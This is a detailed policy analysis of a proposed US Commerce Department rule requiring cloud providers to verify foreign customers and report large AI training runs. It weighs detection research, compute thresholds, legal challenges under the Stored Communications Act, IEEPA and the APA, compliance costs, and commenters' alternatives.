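*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of computing companies in AI regulation, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. It found that a provider could make a coarse judgment from data it already had for billing. For example, a customer who rents many AI chips on a very fast shared network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The paper's six interviews with large and small commercial providers also indicated that companies often collected technical measurements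 of customers' workloads to improve their services.

The two accounts may describe different companies. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses. They may well know little about their customers' software, but they are unlikely to own a cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in a month. A company that owns one would probably have engineers who watch its performance closely.

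Still, in July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as an open question whether providers could use such data to reliably detect training runs that exceeded a threshold. Researchers have made considerable progress since then.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether routine readings from Nvidia chips would reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings each second, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the customer's model or data. Over 1,404 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the rest. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads.

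With a 3 percent error rate, a provider that checked every customer would wrongly flag about 60 of every 2,000 foreign customers who weren't training models, which would be a nuisance. But the provider could check only the very few customers who rent enough chips to approach 10^26 operations, and investigate each alarm by hand. A more serious limitation is that the largest test machines had eight chips, far fewer than 100,000.

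The method also assumes that a cloud customer can't tamper with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari considered a customer who controls its own programs but not the operating system. The proposed rule also covers bare-metal rentals, where the customer has a whole machine and controls its operating system. The provider might then need to take measurements from outside the machine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this with a probe that measures the electric current flowing to a single chip.

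Measuring a whole building's power use would be simpler than attaching a probe to each chip. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication among the chips about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding that rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. It needed only two power readings a second.

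They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still identified at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way needed between 93 and 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied at full scale, the Seoul company's 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

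These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other workloads with similar power patterns could cause false alarms. Even so, "no way of knowing" now looks too strong for a company that runs large AI clusters, though it was more defensible when the coalition wrote it in April 2024.

A reporting rule based on what providers know could discourage them from improving detection. A provider would have to report signs of training that it saw in power meter readings, but without a meter it could truthfully say it didn't know. Not installing one probably wouldn't count as willful avoidance unless the provider already had some reason for suspicion. Commerce could have addressed this by specifying which measurements providers of large clusters had to make.

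### What remains hidden

None of these methods reveals what a model is for. A model that finds vulnerabilities for a bank's security team may produce the same power readings in training as one that finds them for a criminal group. A model's final abilities are also hard to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. A provider monitoring chip temperatures is unlikely to be the first to notice them.

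The provider may even find it hard to count the models. If the Seoul company performed 1.04 × 10^26 operations in June, it might have trained one model above the threshold or two models at about half the threshold each. The provider would see the same total either way, though pauses and restarts might suggest which had happened.

A customer can also split one training run among several accounts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compared this to "structuring" in finance, where people divide transactions to stay below a reporting limit. It expected each provider to find customers using several accounts, and suggested that providers share information to find those using several companies. The proposal's identity checks would have helped with the first task, because accounts with the same beneficial owner would be easier to connect.

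The second task is harder. If the Seoul company split its training evenly between a provider in Oregon and one in Ohio, each provider would see about 5 × 10^25 operations and have nothing to report. Commerce would be best placed to add the two halves together, but it would receive neither figure. The run would fall outside the interim test anyway, because that test covers only training in a single data center.

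Dividing a training run among providers has become more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Infrequent communication leaves fewer traces for providers to notice. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching divided runs. But as Rahman and Tajdari point out, their approach requires each provider to recognize the training on its own machines. The approach would also have required Commerce to collect reports on runs well below whatever threshold it cared about.

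### Would a published number have answered the objections?

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the phrase "could be used" covered almost any large model. Models that help people write software can already help them find and exploit weaknesses in it. Commerce also included misinformation and social engineering, which seemed to bring in models that only produce text or pictures and can't write software.

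That is a fair criticism of the general definition. The minimum of tens of billions of parameters would exclude small models, but Commerce could still cover them under "technical parameters of concern", a term it left undefined. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have made the rule far narrower than the center feared, but only if Commerce had also said that smaller models didn't count.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, lists 33 models up to mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two, both from American companies, have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight other models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate.

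Developers based outside the United States made seven of the 33 models, and the largest of the seven took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered none of them, while a threshold of 10^25 would have covered all seven if their developers had trained them on American cloud services.

The number of models above 10^26 operations has surely risen by December 2026, but an exact count is hard to give because developers often don't publish the information it requires. When Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training operations from its test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would have captured more customers every year, so Commerce would have had to keep deciding whether to raise it.

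A numerical threshold would also have been a crude measure of danger. The interim test counts a huge weather-forecasting model as a potential cyber threat but excludes a much smaller model that a criminal has trained specifically to break into computers.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could have restored much of the breadth that the center objected to. The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". If Commerce had set its threshold by the computing used in pre-training, as it suggested it might, a student in Nairobi who spent an afternoon adapting a downloaded model to Swahili would have met the condition if the model had been pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The provider might then have had to report the student. Commerce could have prevented this by counting only the operations the customer performed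 on the provider's machines.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the reporting duty because providers can't see what their customers are doing and because the definition gave them no workable standard. Even a model that generates phone numbers to dial could help an attacker, it said, so to be safe a provider would have to report every deal that involved a foreign customer and any AI model. A published numerical threshold would largely have resolved the complaint about the definition, but not the one about what providers can see.

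The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own certification of whether its model met the conditions. This helps when the customer is honest, because the Seoul company knows how many operations it plans to perform and whether it will train one model or three, while the provider can only estimate. But an attacker would have a strong reason to lie and little to fear. Section 7.309 prohibits false statements to Commerce, including those made through another person, but a false certification would normally stay in the provider's files because it would lead the provider not to report.

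The coalition's comment suggests a way to improve its request about AI models. To support safe harbors for identity checks, the coalition cited a federal rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from program makers, unless the distributor knows or should have known that a certification is false. The request about AI models omits that exception. With it, a provider couldn't accept the Seoul company's story about a chatbot if the provider's own power readings showed three weeks of training.

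Certifications would work best alongside a number that the provider could check itself. Commerce could have set a threshold for rented capacity, calculated from the number of chips, their maximum speed and the length of the contract. The Seoul company's contract allows at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the provider would ask for a certification and compare it with what it could see. A customer renting 100 of the same chips for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^23 operations, hundreds of times below the threshold, so the provider wouldn't need to ask it anything.

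## Did the law allow Commerce to divide the work this way?

A training report would have given Commerce a foreign customer's name, address and payment details without a subpoena, which a 1986 privacy law appears to forbid. Commenters also doubted that the emergency powers behind the proposal covered American customers, and that Commerce could set the technical conditions for AI models without public comment. No court appears to have ruled on any of these objections. Courts generally review only final rules, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists this one as proposed but not finalized.

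### Could Commerce collect customer records without a subpoena?

The privacy law is the Stored Communications Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) describes as a ban on disclosure with exceptions, such as when the government compels a provider to disclose something. Salgado and Litt argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024) that the training reports conflict with the Act. Litt had been general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Salgado a Justice Department prosecutor, so neither was an obvious opponent of government access to data. The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same argument six days later and cited them.

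The argument starts from two similar definitions. The Act covers a "remote computing service", which offers the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. Commerce's definition of IaaS covers "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". A company that rents servers to the public seems to fit both.

Such a company may not give the government information about a customer unless officials have a subpoena, court order or search warrant, or an exception applies. The protected information includes the customer's name, address and means of payment, all of which section 7.308 requires in a report. The center thought even a subpoena might not be enough to obtain records of IP addresses. The Act's emergency exception doesn't help Commerce, because it requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A president's declaration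 of a national emergency over cyberattacks doesn't establish such a risk for every foreign customer who trains a model.

Salgado and Litt added that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal, is itself a statute, but it dates from 1977 and is more general. Courts normally let a later, more specific law prevail. Congress added the exception for threats to life after the September 11 attacks but never added one for emergencies that a president declares.

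The government's best reply is probably that IEEPA also has a specific provision, which lets the president require people to keep records of the transactions it covers and provide reports about them. But courts try to give effect to both laws when they can, and here they easily could. Commerce could demand reports from businesses in general, and get a subpoena when the Stored Communications Act protects the records. If IEEPA always overrode the Act, a president could suspend the Act for foreign customers by declaring an emergency that involved them.

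Consent looks more promising, because the Act permits disclosure when the customer agrees. Commerce could have told providers to rent large clusters only to foreign customers who agreed in advance to be reported. The center wrote that the consent exception doesn't apply, which is right about the proposal as drafted, since section 7.308 doesn't require providers to ask for consent. It's uncertain whether a court would accept consent that the government had made a condition of service.

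The Act might not cover some training reports. In two of Commerce's four examples, a US company trains the model itself for a foreign client, so it may not be offering computing to the public. The center suggested limiting section 7.308 to companies that the Act doesn't cover. That would be lawful but would leave out the ordinary cloud rentals that Commerce was most worried about.

Commerce's proposal didn't answer the objection. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule would not conflict with any federal rules, but didn't mention the Act. Salgado and Litt acknowledged that Commerce might have an explanation it hadn't given. Without one, they seem to be right about most cloud providers.

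A later decision suggests that the federal appeals court in Washington takes the Act's procedures seriously. In *In re Sealed Case* (2025), the government wanted to decide for itself which of its subpoenas to the social media company X would stay secret from users. *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* reports that the court refused because the Act gives that decision to a court. The case was about secrecy, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

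### Who would have had to act first?

The Act would have changed the order in which companies and officials make their decisions. Suppose the company in Seoul signs its contract and tells the provider in Oregon that it will train a large model. Under section 7.308, the provider decides that this is a covered transaction and sends the customer's details to Commerce, which may never have heard of the company. Under the Act, officials would need an investigation, and usually a particular customer in mind, before they saw any information.

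| Route to the customer's details | Who acts first | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Report under section 7.308 | The provider | The provider's knowledge of a covered transaction |
| Subpoena | The government | A criminal investigation, or a law that gives the agency an administrative subpoena |
| Court order or warrant | The government | A judge's approval |
| National security letter | The government | An investigation to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying |

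None of these routes suits the Seoul company. It has done nothing illegal, and training a large model is not by itself a sign of spying. If the government could act only on suspicion, it would mostly learn about customers it already suspected, but Commerce wanted the reports to find the others.

Commerce could have asked providers to report only that an unnamed foreign customer had begun a run of 10^26 operations, and officials could then have tried to justify a subpoena for the name. This would still have carried some legal risk, because the Act also protects other information about a customer, but it would have been much easier to defend than requiring providers to send everything at once.

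The identity records in section 7.302 don't have this problem. The center objected to them on privacy grounds but accepted that requiring companies to keep them raises no concern under the Act. The provider holds the records, and an official who wants them has to name a customer and obtain the right legal process. The Act therefore lets providers identify their customers but stops them from automatically sharing that information with the government.

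### Did IEEPA reach American customers?

The president can use IEEPA only during a declared emergency. The president continued the relevant emergency in March 2026, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the 2021 order on cloud customers among the measures taken under it. What the president may regulate during the emergency is harder to determine. The statute covers transactions that involve "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

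The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the identity checks go further than this, because providers can't find their foreign customers without also asking the American ones. If a student in Ohio rents a server from a company in Texas, the company must check the student's claim to be American, even though no foreigner has an interest in the server.

Commerce could have replied that it was regulating the company's foreign business, and that this requires sorting customers, just as a bar has to check adults' IDs to enforce a drinking age. Sanctions under IEEPA already work similarly, since a bank has to check all its customers against the sanctions list to know whom to refuse. But sanctions forbid the foreign transaction and let the bank decide how to avoid it, while Commerce would have prescribed the check itself. IEEPA's provision on records and reports may authorize that requirement,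 because it covers information the government needs to enforce the president's other powers under the statute.

This reply works well for the text of section 7.302, under which the rule stops applying once the provider determines that everyone involved is American. But in the preamble, Commerce also demands the same minimum data from every prospective customer, including the student, and the reply doesn't justify that demand well. Commerce could have removed most of the risk by dropping the demand.

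The coalition relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about President Jimmy Carter's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the Court held that IEEPA's text did not authorize the suspension, which helps the coalition. But the Court upheld the suspension anyway, partly because IEEPA showed that Congress accepted broad action by presidents in such matters, and Commerce could have quoted that reasoning.

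### What the tariff decision changes

Neither side can now rely much on *Dames & Moore*, because the Supreme Court called it exceedingly narrow in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026). Six justices held in that case that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs, reasoning that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

The holding does little to weaken the proposal, which imposed no tax, and part of the Court's reasoning helps it. The Court described the actions IEEPA authorizes as "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Special measures against named foreigners resemble the first kind. A Texas company that rents servers to foreigners is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, so checks on those customers fit the second. The Court had no reason to consider whether the company's dealings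 with the student in Ohio would also fit.

Chief Justice John Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. He saw no exception for emergencies. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it doesn't bind lower courts. A cloud company might still argue that nationwide identity checks are a surprising power to find in a 1977 statute, but the rule's economic stakes were far smaller than those of the tariffs. Roberts called the tariffs' consequences "astonishing", while Commerce's highest cost estimate for its rule was under $172 million.

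### Were cloud services "information"?

IEEPA gives the president no power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the movement of "information or informational materials" across borders. The coalition argued that proxy services and domain name resolution exist to transmit information, and that identity checks would indirectly regulate that transmission by making these services more expensive for foreigners.

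That objection to the checks seems too broad. Almost any rule for a communications company raises its costs, and a customer who passes the check can still send whatever the service allows. The coalition's argument is stronger for customers who can't safely give their names, such as people who use a proxy to get around censorship, because an identity rule may prevent them from sending the information at all.

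The exception would probably have mattered more for special measures. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), which the coalition cited on a different point, a federal judge in Washington blocked Commerce from cutting TikTok off from American hosting and content delivery services, finding that the ban probably violated this same exception. If Commerce had used section 7.307 to bar everyone in a country from American servers, it would also have barred that country's newspapers, which could have cited the TikTok case. A measure against one hosting company that ignored attacks would have been easier to defend.

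### Could Commerce issue "binding interpretations" without asking?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule can bind anyone. Interpretive rules are exempt, and Commerce planned to use them to set and update the technical conditions for AI models.

The coalition argued that these would be interpretive in name only. It cited decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington that distinguish interpretive rules from legislative rules, which need public comment. An interpretive rule states something that the existing text "compels or logically justifies", while a legislative rule adds to people's legal duties on the agency's own authority.

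*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which the coalition also cited, shows how the tests apply to numbers. A regulation required sound structures for holding animals, and the department read it as requiring a fence at least eight feet high around dangerous animals. An appeals court held that nobody could derive the eight-foot minimum from that general wording by interpretation alone, so the department had to take comments before imposing it.

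Commerce would have had the same difficulty. Its regulation refers to models whose capabilities "could be used" for cyberattacks, and nothing in that wording supports a threshold of 10^26 operations over one of 10^25. Choosing between those numbers means deciding who must report, and Commerce came close to conceding this when it called its future determination "binding".

Commerce had possible answers but gave none of them in the proposal. The APA's comment requirement doesn't apply to rules that involve a foreign affairs function, and agencies often rely on this exemption when they issue sanctions under IEEPA. An agency can also skip comments for good cause, such as when delay would be dangerous. Commerce could also have said that the president had told it to set the conditions, but this answer is weaker because an executive order doesn't release an agency from the APA.

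If the coalition had won, Commerce would still have chosen the threshold, but it would have had to show providers a draft first. A comment period as long as the one for the proposal would have added three months to each update. That seems a reasonable delay for a number that determines whether a company has broken the law. Commerce could also have put the first threshold in the proposal itself and kept the quicker procedure for urgent changes.

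On 28 June 2024, two months after comments closed, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Commerce therefore could not have expected courts to defer to its view of how far IEEPA reaches. The decision matters less for the other two laws. Courts were never likely to defer to Commerce on the Stored Communications Act, because Commerce doesn't administer it. The AI conditions would have interpreted Commerce's own regulation, while *Loper Bright* is about statutes, and the decision doesn't change when an agency has to take comments.

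### Was the record good enough?

Even if an agency follows the right procedure, a court can set aside its rule as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. The coalition pointed out that this test also applies to agencies acting under IEEPA. It argued that Commerce had greatly underestimated the costs and had no evidence that identity checks reduce attacks.

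A court wouldn't have struck down the rule just because Commerce didn't put a monetary value on its benefits. Agencies may act on uncertain evidence, especially about national security, if they explain their reasoning and respond to serious criticism. A court would also have judged the final rule and the explanation published with it, so Commerce still had time to improve both.

Commerce rejected the option of no rule because both presidential orders said the secretary "shall propose" regulations. This explains why Commerce published a proposal, but Commerce would have needed a further reason to adopt one after reading the comments.

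The coalition also attacked the definition of IaaS, citing *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC*, which the appeals court in Washington had decided the same month. The Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese surveillance cameras for use in "critical infrastructure". The court upheld the restrictions but sent the definition back to the agency because it was too broad and gave companies no comprehensible guidance. A court might have treated Commerce's rule similarly, leaving the identity checks in place for ordinary rented servers while Commerce worked out which other services to include.

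## What evidence and alternatives did commenters offer?

Opponents of the rule, including the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, relied heavily on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). The committee, whose members come mostly from technology and telecommunications companies, concluded four months before Commerce published its proposal that making cloud companies verify their foreign customers was unlikely to reduce attacks.

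### Do identity checks reveal dangerous customers?

The White House asked NSTAC for the study in December 2022 and told the committee to keep to "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". The committee heard from about 60 people, including officials from the FBI, the Treasury and Commerce, as well as bankers and staff of cloud and security companies. It didn't test any identity checks or count any attacks. It acknowledged that nobody had good documentation of how common the abuse was, and that it had seen no rigorous studies of policies that treat foreign and domestic abusers differently. One government official told the committee that there was no data on whether an identity requirement would be useful.

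A Microsoft executive chaired the committee, and executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the study. Members approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023, according to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). The finding is therefore the opinion of well-informed people, many of them from companies that would have had to follow the rule. The finding is also milder in the minutes than in the report. The Broadcom executive told members that identity checks "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse, which leaves open whether they would help alongside other measures.

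The committee's main reason was that the attackers who most worry investigators are also the best at passing as Americans, and a rule that applied only to foreigners would give them more reason to do so. Some people who briefed the committee expected the rule to expand the market in stolen identities. Others thought attackers would move to foreign providers that don't cooperate with the United States. This would hurt agencies that depend on American legal process, though it might suit agencies that collect intelligence abroad.

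Part of the finding was out of date by January 2024. The committee had assessed the 2021 order, including its requirement for national identification numbers, which Commerce later dropped. People who briefed the committee had also complained that the checks would miss the customers of foreign resellers, but section 7.303 would largely have closed that gap.

NSTAC described three ways for an attacker to get a server: open an account in the ordinary way, open one with a stolen card or identity, or take over a legitimate customer's account. Identity checks can stop some attackers who use the second method but very few who use the third. Suppose the checks stop half of those who use false identities. They would stop 20 of every 100 attackers if 40 used that method, but only five if 10 did and most took over accounts instead. Neither the committee nor Commerce knew the real proportions, so neither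 could say how well the checks would work. Attackers who failed a check could also switch to taking over accounts.

But the committee saw some value in identity information. Its examples of good practice included companies that collect a name, address and phone number at sign-up and may refuse an account if the mailing address is in a different place from the phone number or internet address. The committee objected to the government requiring companies to collect a fixed set of data from foreigners.

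### Do the records help after an attack?

The government claimed more narrowly that better records would help investigators after an attack, even if the customer gave a false name. If an attacker rents five servers under five stolen identities but pays for all of them from the same cryptocurrency wallet, the payment records connect the servers. Investigators who know about one server can then find the other four and perhaps warn their victims.

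NSTAC offered some support for this in an appendix. Companies that register domain names have published less information about their customers since European privacy law tightened, and the committee reported that this had made it harder to tell whether a domain used in an attack was connected to others. The published information had evidently been useful, even though attackers could lie on the registration form.

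Industry representatives told the committee that the value of identity checks for investigations was unproven. This objection is reasonable for direct customers, because providers usually already have their email addresses and payment details. The rule would have added more information about the customers of foreign resellers, because those resellers may keep no records. NSTAC described foreign resellers as a tiny part of the business, but they could still account for a larger share of attacks than of sales.

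Commerce could have tested the claim about investigations before it proposed the rule. The FBI could have taken, say, 200 closed investigations that led to a rented American server and counted how many had stalled because nobody held a record the rule would have required. A count of 80 would have been a strong argument for the rule, and three a strong argument against it. The preamble contains no such count. On the evidence available, the claim about investigations is more plausible than the claim about prevention, but the government hadn't shown how large the benefit would be.

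### How much would the checks cost?

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, for between 25 and 1,837 companies, with one-time expenses spread over ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected a provider to need 20 minutes on average to collect, verify and record a customer's identity, or about $39 of a manager's time. It also assumed that each company would open at most 1,000 new accounts a year. Multiplying these figures gives $71.5 million for identity checks in the high estimate, slightly less than the $72.8 million companies would spend on updating their written programs.

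Commerce estimated that a rule about checking customers would cost more in paperwork than in checks, which is odd. It probably assumed too few customers. At its price of $39 per check, a provider with a million new foreign customers a year would spend $39 million on checks. Software could make each check much cheaper, but Commerce's estimate doesn't include the cost of building or buying it.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition responded to Commerce's estimate of the cost per review by citing a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, a company that sells software for customer reviews. The banks reported that each review cost $500 to $4,500, or 13 to 115 times Commerce's estimate, and took 31 to 210 days.

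These figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking most cloud customers. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees on reviews, and most completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most eight reviews per employee each month, and perhaps fewer than one. Banks don't take that long to open a student's checking account, so the survey probably covers large corporate clients. A bank has to understand such a client's business and watch for money laundering, but the proposal would not have required a provider to judge whether a customer's money came from crime.

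The comparison is better for a foreign company with several layers of owners, because a provider might need days to identify them. Suppose a provider has 1,000 new foreign customers, of which 950 take 20 minutes each to check and 50 are complicated companies that cost $500 each to check. The total is about $62,000, compared with $39,000 if every check took 20 minutes. Commerce's average was therefore probably too low for providers with many business customers, but by much less than the survey suggests. NSTAC had looked for data to compare banks with cloud companies and found none.

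The coalition had a stronger argument about startup costs. Commerce estimated that developing a program would take about two weeks of a manager's time. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because existing sign-up systems can't check a passport or compare it with a live photograph. If all 1,837 companies spent $1 million, the total would be over $1.8 billion. Many would spend much less, since resellers could adopt their suppliers' programs and the rule didn't require photographs, but Commerce should have included some engineering costs.

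Neither side could estimate the cost of losing customers. The best evidence came from one company, which told NSTAC that another government's identity rules had significantly hurt its business in that country because customers didn't want to hand over the extra information. Some briefers feared that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most from an American rule, especially in countries where customers worry less about Chinese data collection.

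Commerce could have calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, even without putting a money value on the rule's benefits. If an average attack costs its victims $5 million, the rule would have to prevent 35 attacks a year to justify the highest cost estimate, and preventing one would more than cover the lowest. Commenters could then have argued about whether preventing 35 was realistic.

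Commerce considered exempting small companies, which would have removed most of the 1,837 from the rule. It refused because attackers could then use the exempt companies. This reasoning seems right for cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only one cheap server, but it is much less convincing for AI training, because few small companies own enough chips to train a large model.

### Which decisions would commenters have moved?

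Commerce received nearly 500 comments, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024). Some organizations appear more than once. The coalition, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce each wrote separately and also signed a joint letter from eleven associations, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). Others advocated for consumers, including the Consumer Choice Center in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024).

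The table compares their main alternatives with the earlier recommendations from NSTAC.

| Source | What it wanted | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Safe harbors | Customers would state who they are, and providers could usually believe them |
| CCIA and ten other associations | More use of abuse detection; AI reports only for countries of concern | Providers would judge conduct; the government would choose the countries |
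| BSA | Separate rules for identity and AI, with AI checks aimed at the most capable models | The government would define those models; providers would check the customers training them |
| NetChoice | Voluntary identity checks; reports of malicious activity instead of AI training | Providers would judge conduct |
| Consumer Choice Center | No new data collection from Americans; use of existing legal process | Investigators and courts would decide whose records to seek |
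| NSTAC | Shared warnings and best practices | Agencies and companies would identify attackers together |

### Checking everyone, or taking their word

Some commenters wanted stricter checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that commenters on its 2021 notice generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and that many wanted the rule to cover as many companies as possible. Many also hoped the rule would give police better access to information about domain name owners.

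Film studios were among those who favored broad coverage. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that the definition of IaaS covered web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. Studios presumably wanted to identify who runs pirate websites. Piracy is a real problem for them, but it is a different problem from foreign cyberattacks, and using such a broad definition to address it would have made many more companies responsible for checking their customers.

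Verifying every customer would have answered the committee's best objection, because an attacker would have gained nothing by pretending to be American. It would also have spared providers the difficult job of sorting foreigners from Americans. But Americans would have had to prove their identities too. The president's order authorized verification only of foreign persons, so Commerce would have needed a new order and probably a new law.

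The coalition proposed safe harbors that would have let a provider accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to think the statement false. For a foreign company, the provider could have met the ownership requirement by asking for the information at least twice, during and after sign-up, and then once a year. These requests could have been sent by email, and the provider would have met the requirement even if the company never answered. To qualify for the safe harbors, a provider would have needed policies or contracts that let it suspend customers it suspected of illegal activity.

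This would have given providers certainty at very little cost, but it would hardly have verified customers, because an attacker could type in a false name. Commerce could have offered a better safe harbor by listing real checks, such as confirming a phone number and matching the customer's name to a payment card. It had already asked commenters whether to require payment or email verification.

According to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024), Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Amazon Web Services raised concerns about security. Microsoft and Google had argued earlier that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*. That may well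 be true of the largest companies, but it is less likely to be true of small ones, which NSTAC found don't always have basic protection against fraud and stolen accounts.

### Warrants, reports and warnings

The Consumer Choice Center would have left the first judgment about a customer to investigators, who can already use warrants and subpoenas to get a provider's records. It also warned that hackers would try to steal the stored data. The center's approach would have protected privacy, but it would not have addressed the government's complaint that resellers often had no records for investigators to obtain.

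NetChoice wanted voluntary best practices for identity checks. It also wanted criteria for identifying high-risk foreign customers, but it didn't propose any or say who should write them. It thought providers should report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI, instead of legitimate AI training. This would have spared the company in Seoul a report about a harmless model. But a model in training hasn't been used in an attack, so the government would have learned about a dangerous one only after somebody used it.

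Banks already report suspicious activity, and NSTAC had considered whether cloud companies should do the same. It wanted more study first, because nobody had explained what would be suspicious enough to report, how the reports would help, or how the government would protect the data. Reports that named customers could also raise problems under the Stored Communications Act, as the AI training reports did.

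The committee's own approach depended more on the government sharing what it knew. It made six recommendations:

- a national strategy against the abuse of American infrastructure
- a working group of agencies and companies to analyze attacks as they happen
- a trial of technology for sharing data without revealing personal details
- a task force to write best practices, including for dealing with resellers
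- more intelligence sharing with allies
- changes to the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats

The joint letter from CCIA and the other associations overstated the committee's fourth recommendation by describing it as support for an abuse deterrence program. The committee had recommended writing best practices that could later become the basis for exemptions from the identity checks.

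The working group is the most interesting of the six for the question of who should judge a customer. It would have looked for attackers who were using several companies' systems, decided what to share about them, and considered whether to act together. Suppose the National Security Agency learns that a hostile government pays for servers with a particular cryptocurrency wallet. It could give the wallet's address to the providers, and each could search its own accounts for it. The agency would judge who was dangerous, which no provider could have done alone, and nobody would need to collect passports from large numbers of customers.

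Warnings have limits too. Agencies can't freely share classified or grand jury information, and many people who need it have no security clearance. A provider can also act on a warning only if it holds the detail the warning mentions, so warnings would work better alongside some customer records. A weakness of the proposal is that it required companies to collect so much without requiring the government to warn them about anyone.

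Providers may also hesitate to act on uncertain warnings because, as NSTAC noted, they have little legal protection if they mistake a legitimate customer for an attacker and cut it off. The committee suggested extending the 2015 law, but that law mostly protects companies that share information about threats, so extending it would have done less to protect providers that cut off the wrong customer.

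### A few large customers instead of many small ones

The joint letter suggested limiting the AI reports to customers from countries of concern, partly to avoid upsetting allies. The government would have decided in advance which countries to list, and providers would have had far fewer customers to report. They probably wouldn't have had to report the Seoul company. But a developer in a listed country could have rented chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. To catch that, providers would have had to ask who owned the subsidiary, and several of the letter's signatories had complained about the burden of such questions.

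BSA instead wrote that know-your-customer requirements could play an important role in overseeing AI if Commerce aimed them at the most capable models. Like the eleven associations, it wanted a separate rule for this. The 2023 AI policy paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* had already made a similar proposal, in which the government would work with industry to set a threshold high enough to exempt most customers.

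This was probably the best of the alternatives for AI training. An attacker can rent a $10 server from any of hundreds of companies, but few companies can supply the computing for a very large model, and few of their customers could afford it. A provider could afford to check those customers properly. Even at $4,500 each, the highest price in the bank survey, reviewing 100 of them would cost $450,000. Commerce would still have had to set the threshold, and providers to notice customers who split their training to stay below it.

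## Was the proposal adopted, and who judges foreign cloud customers now?

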